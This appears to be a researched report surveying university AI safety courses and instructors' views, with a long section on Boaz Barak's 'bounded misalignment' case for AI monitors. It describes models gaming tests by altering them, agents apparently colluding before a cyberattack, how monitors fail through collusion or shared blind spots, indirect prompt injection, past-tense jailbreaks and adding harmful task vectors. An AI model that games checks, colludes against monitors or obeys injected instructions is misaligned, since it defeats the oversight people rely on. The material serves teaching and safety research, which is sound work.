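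The guest list also became less dominated by the big developers. Barak (2026) lists a session on recursive self-improvement with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Two academic economists, Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, replaced OpenAI's chief economist for the economics class. In a guest lecture on 22 October, *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) asked who should control AI and whether anyone can control openly released models.

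Some practical changes closely match the complaints, and Barak and his staff presumably made them with the evaluation in mind. The course now uses Canvas. It has moved out of a room whose group tables, according to the critic of the industry's work, made whole-class discussion difficult. It also has seven teaching fellows instead of four, which should help with feedback.

### Barak's views on how AI could go badly

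Barak explained his own views at length in July 2026 in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*. He imagines that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. He considers five overlapping families of outcomes:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
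- AI systems escape human control and disempower people or harm them on a large scale.
- A few people gain control of a democratic country, through extreme wealth or by making its government authoritarian.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- Many smaller problems combine into a disaster with no single cause, which Barak calls a "hot mess".

If things go badly, he thinks the hot mess is the most likely outcome. In one of his scenarios, voters blame AI for job losses, and data centre construction slows. Computing power becomes scarce and companies reserve it for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the US government stops the general release of new models, so only AI companies and security agencies have the best ones. China begins a secret programme of its own, and eventually one side strikes first because it thinks its lead is temporary.

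The ban on new models in that story is a safety measure that helps cause the disaster. Barak worries that restricting AI to keep it away from dangerous people can also leave it in the hands of a powerful few, so he wants restrictions to be narrow and to address measurable risks. In cybersecurity, he expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, since it makes bugs cheaper to fix and could give a small hospital round-the-clock protection. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he thinks models that refuse dangerous requests mainly provide time to improve vaccines, detect outbreaks earlier and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

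Barak is particularly concerned about concentrated power because a government needs people to carry out its orders, and people can resign or leak, while AI systems that pursued its political opponents might do neither. He supports good character in AI but thinks that relying on it to make AI systems refuse to take part in a power grab would be a poor defence. An AI system in a classified setting can't go home, talk to a neighbour or read the news, so it may not know what its work is for. He also doesn't want AI companies to decide when their systems should leak a government's secrets.

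Barak would rather use AI to watch the government. People could give an AI monitor access to secret files and erase its memory afterwards, and officials couldn't hide misconduct from it under piles of paperwork. But somebody has to give the monitor its instructions, and a government that wanted to abuse its power would try to control those too. So Barak argues that oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens all need strong AI of their own. Legislatures and courts would have to act quickly to make this happen, and he says they have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch.

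Barak thinks a pause in AI development should be among the options if outsiders could verify it. He is most convinced by the argument that a pause would let safety research catch up. But he thinks governments might not use the time well, and he fears that some kinds of pause would intensify competition or entrench the leading companies.

### Bounded misalignment

Barak's plan for monitoring depends on what he calls "bounded misalignment", the claim that when current models fail, their failures are related to the task. A model may misunderstand an instruction, or carry it out in a way the user would never have wanted. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might cheat by altering the tests. But Barak thinks it generally won't pretend to work on the program while secretly pursuing a long-term goal of its own.

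If he is right, one AI model can monitor another as it does a task. Either may fail, but they won't collude, because they share no hidden goal. People can then catch more failures by adding monitors or giving them better instructions. They can also use a monitor more capable than the model it watches, whereas someone who feared scheming might trust only a weaker monitor.

If each monitor detects 70% of serious violations and the monitors make mistakes independently, three monitors would all miss a violation with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so together they would catch about 97%. If the monitors were colluding with the model, a hundred of them might catch nothing. Even monitors that don't collude may have the same blind spots if they are built from the same model, and if 10% of violations fall into a shared blind spot, adding monitors can never raise the detection rate above 90%.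 Barak's argument therefore requires both that the monitors don't collude and that they fail in different ways.

Barak's evidence for bounded misalignment is that models are already very capable but do not seem to scheme. His example is the OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so a model like that can clearly make long plans. The example is weaker as evidence about hidden goals, since a model with a hidden goal might also solve the problem. Barak acknowledges that testing for scheming is difficult and will get harder. He wants developers to monitor models throughout training so that they notice scheming before a model becomes good at hiding it.

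The following month, Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated before a July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This makes collusion harder to dismiss, but it doesn't refute Barak. Agents that cooperate on a task may still be pursuing that task, and they can cooperate without any of them being a monitor that protects the agent it was supposed to watch. Barak had already said that he was not proving his claim and that it might not hold for more capable models. He thought careful monitoring would reveal a change, but that is reassuring only if some of the evidence comes from sources other than the AI monitors whose honesty is in doubt.

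Barak is similarly uncertain about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. He expects misalignment to shrink or grow with each generation, since it is unlikely to stay exactly constant. A 10% reduction per generation would leave about 35% of the original misalignment after ten generations, while a 10% increase would multiply it by about 2.6. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink through investment and good execution, without new discoveries, but he says this "remains to be seen".

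### Barak's job at OpenAI

Barak disclosed his position at OpenAI in the 2025 syllabus as a potential conflict of interest. He promised to discuss models from several companies and told students they could take any concerns to him, the other staff or the university administration. He added that he would count it as a success if graduates of the course worked on AI safety anywhere, including at OpenAI's competitors.

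His job also affected the choice of speakers. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), he mentioned that OpenAI staff were easier for him to get. A reader was surprised, because other safety programmes had attracted speakers from across the field, and suggested sending cold emails. Barak replied that he had already confirmed several great lecturers from outside OpenAI.

A reader of Rinberg's account had a more basic objection. OpenAI writes on its alignment blog about developing and deploying AI capable of recursive self-improvement, which the reader considered at least as dangerous as building mirror-life bacteria (synthetic organisms that immune systems might not recognise). The reader worried that courses like Barak's would skip such concerns and focus on short-term harms that could embarrass AI companies.

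Another reader replied that a link to OpenAI was acceptable as long as the instructor made clear that many reasonable people think AI companies are acting very irresponsibly. This reader somewhat trusted Barak to do so, and was more concerned that academics with the strongest fears about AI rarely get the chance to teach such courses.

Barak's 2025 course had a whole class on recursive self-improvement and another on scheming, but most of the readings on self-improvement were about how fast it might happen and how it would affect the economy, rather than whether anyone should attempt it. In his essay, he also favours continued public access to the most advanced models, which is good for OpenAI's business. He says his opinions are his own, and his worry about concentrated power is a serious reason for that access, but students should know about both that worry and OpenAI's commercial interest.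 Grosse, who works at Anthropic, is in a similar position.

### An offer to fund similar courses

Rinberg wants other universities to run the course, and he published much of its material to help them. A grantmaker at "cG" (presumably Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy) responded by inviting faculty members and graduate students at research universities to fill in an interest form. The grantmaker said the funder might help with administrative costs.

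Speakers and staff time may be harder to find than money. Barak has unusually good connections, though Rinberg believes the format would also work with less famous speakers. Rinberg is more insistent that the course needs teaching fellows willing to put in a great deal of time, as he did on the first run, at least until its structure is more settled.

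## Who teaches AI safety in the UK, continental Europe and Asia?

Fazl Barez, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, taught AI Safety and Alignment at Oxford from 13 to 17 October 2025. The course lasted five days, whereas Barak's at Harvard takes a semester. In continental Europe, Tübingen and Paris have full courses for master's students, and several other German universities have smaller seminars. Universities in Beijing publish less about what they teach, though a group at Peking University has written a long survey of alignment.

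### Oxford's five-day course

Any Oxford student could attend the lectures, which took up three hours each morning from Monday to Thursday. Barez reserved the afternoon labs for students in AIMS, a doctoral programme in autonomous intelligent machines and systems. He planned to record the lectures and release the lab materials. The University of Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment* (2025) gives this programme:

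| Day | Lectures | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Outer and inner alignment; deceptive alignment, sandbagging and scheming | Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds |
| Tuesday | How developers train and align frontier models; evaluation; scalable oversight | RLHF and constitutional AI |
| Wednesday | Interpretability; scheming, sandbagging and monitoring; sleeper agents | Activation patching in a language model |
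| Thursday | Governance; economic effects; security and dual-use risks | Policy practicum |
| Friday | Guest speakers | None |

Outer alignment means that developers have chosen the right objective, and inner alignment means that the model has learned to pursue it. Monday's lab let students see both kinds of failure in a grid world, a simulated board on which an agent moves from square to square. Suppose an agent earns a point for reaching a coin, and the coin is always in the top right corner during training. The agent may learn to go to that corner, and will keep going there after someone moves the coin. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the reward was right but the agent learned the wrong goal. Now suppose the coin reappears whenever the agent steps off its square, and the agent steps on and off forever instead of exploring the board. This is called specification gaming, or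 proxy gaming. Training on more varied boards would help with the first problem but not the second.

On Tuesday the students moved on to language models. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles, and AI judgements replace many of the human judgements used in RLHF. The lectures also covered weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

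Activation patching, the subject of Wednesday's lab, is a way to find out which part of a model matters for a particular answer. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the text. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one small group of activations with the saved ones. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that group carries information about the landmark. If the answer doesn't change, the group might still matter, since a model can store the same information in several places.

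Friday's guest speakers were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Neel Nanda and Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, and Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Two of the four worked for an AI developer, compared with eight of the ten guests on Barak's 2025 syllabus. David Krueger, who later signed the statement against Anthropic, was one of two guest tutors.

To pass, AIMS students had to take part in the labs and write a 1,500-word report, due the following Monday, on one way alignment can fail. The course had 24 hours of lectures and labs, compared with nearly 39 hours of class at Harvard, and students had no time for a research project like the one Barak set.

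It is unclear whether the course ran again in October 2026. Its website still describes the 2025 run, but the Foresight Institute's page *Fazl Barez* describes him in the present tense as the course's teacher.

Barez's main concern is whether people will be able to "inspect, correct, and trust" AI systems. According to the University of Oxford's page *Fazl Barez*, he works on checking whether a model's stated reasoning matches the computation that produced its answer, and on making interpretability findings usable by overseers. He also studies how advanced AI may affect human agency and institutions' control. He has consulted for Anthropic.

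### Tübingen's master's course

Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping taught AI Safety at Tübingen from 13 April to 20 July 2026. The University of Tübingen's *AI Safety* (2026) lists two hours of exercises and a two-hour lecture every Monday, for master's students in machine learning, computer science and related fields. The course was worth six credits, or about 180 hours of work, including 60 in class. Students did a project and sat a closed-book exam.

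The description of the University of Tübingen's module *AI Safety* begins with technical weaknesses: adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injections and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). It continues with emergent misalignment, scalable oversight and AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned). Other subjects are interpretability, evaluation, watermarking, the detection of AI-generated text, copyright, and predicting what future systems will be able to do. The description doesn't give the order of the lectures or the content of the exercises. Andriushchenko writes on his home page that all the materials are on GitHub.

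Several of these topics come from the instructors' own research. In 2023, Abdelnabi and her colleagues named indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an assistant asked to summarise an email might follow a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox. She also says that in 2020 her group was the first to call for watermarks in AI-generated text and images.

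One common way to watermark text is to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before the model writes each word, using the previous word as a key. The model then slightly favours green words. A reader won't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. Ordinary text of 200 words should have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. But if a student rewrites half of the text, the expected count falls to about 120. Ordinary text reaches 120 about once in 350 times, so a university that used that threshold on 10,000 essays students had written themselves would wrongly accuse nearly 30 of them.

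The catalogue lists the module as irregular and its next run as "currently not planned". That may only mean nobody has scheduled it yet.

Andriushchenko has been the most explicit of the three about risk. In a September 2025 talk, he called AI "notoriously non-robust" by default (Andriushchenko, 2025, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*). He showed a picture that a model identified as a cat with 92% confidence, and as a vending machine with 99% confidence after a tiny change. He thought language models' safety training was brittle too, and cited his work on whether they still refuse harmful requests rephrased in the past tense. On his home page, he calls getting artificial general intelligence right "one of the most important challenges of our time".

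He also led the chapter on present and future capabilities in the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The British government commissioned the report, and more than 100 experts wrote it under Bengio's leadership. Abdelnabi came to Tübingen from Microsoft, where she assessed security flaws that outsiders had found in its AI products. Her interests include deceptive alignment, manipulation and how models behave when they recognise that they are being tested.

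### The Turing Seminar in Paris

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has taught the Turing Seminar on AGI Safety since 2022, in the MVA master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay and at ENS Ulm. Segerie (2026) describes it as the first university-accredited course in the European Union on the safety of general-purpose AI. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which he runs, has made a similar claim for France. Segerie and CeSIA both have an interest in these claims, but the course was certainly early. Grosse knew of only four earlier courses anywhere when he began teaching in Toronto in 2024.

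The lectures are on YouTube, and Segerie and his colleagues turned the course into a free textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*. Some of his research is on the limits of RLHF. He has also written about whether developers could build advanced AI from code that people can read, instead of training a network and then trying to interpret it.

Segerie campaigns more than most of the other instructors. He started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. Its more than 200 signatories include 12 Nobel laureates and 10 former heads of state. He wants binding international agreements. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper with Bengio and others on which areas of safety research geopolitical rivals could work on together.

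### Seminars in Germany, Estonia and elsewhere

Florian Mai at Bonn taught a seminar called A(G)I Ethics in summer 2025. It covered philosophical and technical questions about artificial general intelligence, including control, systemic risks and policy. In winter 2025/26 he taught AI Alignment, a larger course worth nine credits. Students discussed readings each week, then did a technical project and wrote a six-page report.

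Three other German universities offered seminars that same winter:

- Freiburg's followed Hendrycks's textbook chapter by chapter. The University of Freiburg scheduled machine ethics, collective action problems and governance for the last three weeks.
- Yupei Du's seminar, Saarland University's *LLM safety*, covered privacy, interpretability, alignment, attacks and evaluation.
- RWTH Aachen's *Safety in AI Seminar, Winter Term 2025/2026* was open to 20 master's and senior bachelor's students, who worked in pairs. It used an older and broader sense of safety that included formal verification and applied to planning and scheduling systems as well as neural networks.

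In fall 2023, the University of Tartu in Estonia offered an AI safety course, *Special Course in Machine Learning*, that relied on a public alignment course by Richard Ngo, Krueger and others. The public course was a version of the one that Hendrycks's team had found good on concepts but not on experiments. Tartu's students also did their own project and kept a research journal, with about a page due each week. Using a public course makes it easier for a department to start teaching the subject, since it only needs someone to lead discussions and doesn't have to write the lectures.

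Some universities teach parts of the subject under other names. ETH Zurich has a course, formerly titled Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence, with weekly exercises and a project. In EPFL's seminar *Agentic-Systems Security*, students present papers on attacks against AI agents and how to defend against them. The University of Edinburgh's *CSAI* (2026) included one tutorial on safety alignment in language models, in March 2026. At Amsterdam, Bereska's *academic* lists talks on alignment in 2023 and interpretability in 2024, as well as teaching in the AI master's programme. None of these is clearly a dedicated AI safety course, though the same universities may offer one.

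### IIT Kharagpur

In India, Animesh Mukherjee and Pawan Goyal taught an AI safety course at IIT Kharagpur in spring 2026. IIT Kharagpur's *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists 17 topics, starting with how language models work and ending with "superalignment", the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Two exams counted for 60% of the grade, two programming assignments for 25%, and randomly checked attendance for 15%.

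An unusually large part of the course covered changing a model's behaviour by editing the model directly. One such method uses task vectors. If one of a model's weights is 0.50 and rises to 0.62 after training on harmful examples, the difference, +0.12, is that weight's part of a "harmful" task vector. An engineer subtracts it from the original weight, giving 0.38, and does the same for all the other weights, hoping to move the model away from the harmful behaviour without losing much else.

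An attacker who can change the weights could add the vector instead. This is close to the AI alignment paradox, which is also on the syllabus. The paradox is that the more clearly a model separates good behaviour from bad, the easier it may be for someone to turn one into the other.

The course description defines AI safety broadly enough to include norms and policies, but none of the 17 topics is about governance.

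### Peking University and Tsinghua

Yaodong Yang and Yixin Zhu teach Large Language Models and Alignment at Peking University in the fall, for advanced undergraduates and graduate students. Tsinghua students can also take it, according to an August 2024 entry in Zhu's list of courses. The short description lists theory, algorithms, hardware and accelerated computing, so alignment may be only part of the course. Zhu's course page, *Large Language Models and Alignment*, has no syllabus.

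Yang is also chief scientist for language model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*. His views are easier to find. His group's survey for beginners, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), begins with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. It defines alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, and sets four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). It divides the field into forward alignment, which means training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, which means checking whether it is aligned and governing it accordingly. The group also maintains a website with tutorials and collections of papers.

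Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center* lists Safe RLHF among the group's achievements. Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score, which can hide a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which it treats as a cost. It then looks for the most helpful behaviour whose average cost is no more than zero, by maximising:

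average helpfulness − λ × average cost

Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below the limit. Suppose answer A has a helpfulness of 8 and a cost of +2, while answer B has a helpfulness of 5 and a cost of −1. When λ is 0, A scores higher, but the cost is too high, so λ rises. Both answers score 6 when λ is 1, and B scores higher when λ is above 1.

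However, the limit applies to the average cost. A model that gave answer A a third of the time and B the rest would have an average cost of (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, which is allowed, and would be more helpful than one that always gave B. But if A is a recipe for a poison, giving it a third of the time is far too often. Developers can set a stricter limit, but they would still have to check the worst answers separately.

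A second course, Safety of Large Language Models, ran in Beijing from 16 to 25 April 2025 for graduate students and technical professionals. BIMSA, a mathematics institute in the city, offered it. Tsinghua University's *Safety of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists the course, but does not name an instructor or mention credit. The timetable allows for five sessions totalling about 12 hours, almost exactly as long as Barez's lectures.

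### What Chinese and European courses mean by safety

The BIMSA course is the easiest to compare with Oxford's and Tübingen's, because BIMSA's *Safety of Large Language Models* describes its content.

| | Oxford | Tübingen | BIMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and attacks | Security applications, dual-use risks | Adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, prompt injections, hallucinations | Hallucinations, adversarial attacks |
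| Alignment | Outer and inner alignment, RLHF, constitutional AI, scalable oversight | Emergent misalignment, scalable oversight | Aligning models with human intent and values |
| Deception and control | Deceptive alignment, sandbagging, scheming, monitoring | AI control | Not in the description |
| Society | Governance, economic effects | Copyright, AI-generated content | Not in the description |

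BIMSA's course in Beijing treats safety mainly as making sure a language model gives correct answers and withstands attacks. Tübingen's course starts from the same problems, so in that respect it is closer to BIMSA's than to Oxford's. At Oxford, Barez began with deception and returned to it on Wednesday. BIMSA also spent its first two lectures on how language models work and how developers train them, while Barez covered training in part of one morning.

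The Peking survey is much closer to Oxford's syllabus. Forward alignment corresponds roughly to what Barez teaches on Tuesday, and backward alignment to his sessions on evaluation, monitoring and governance. The clearest difference is ethicality, the survey's fourth goal, which a system could fail even if it followed its operator's intentions perfectly, if those intentions were bad. Neither European course lists ethicality as a topic, although Hendrycks taught machine ethics in 2022 and Freiburg gave it a week.

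Yang's group opens its survey with extinction, so BIMSA's short description isn't good evidence that Chinese academics leave out catastrophic risk. Without a syllabus, it is harder to tell how much of this Yang and Zhu teach in their course.
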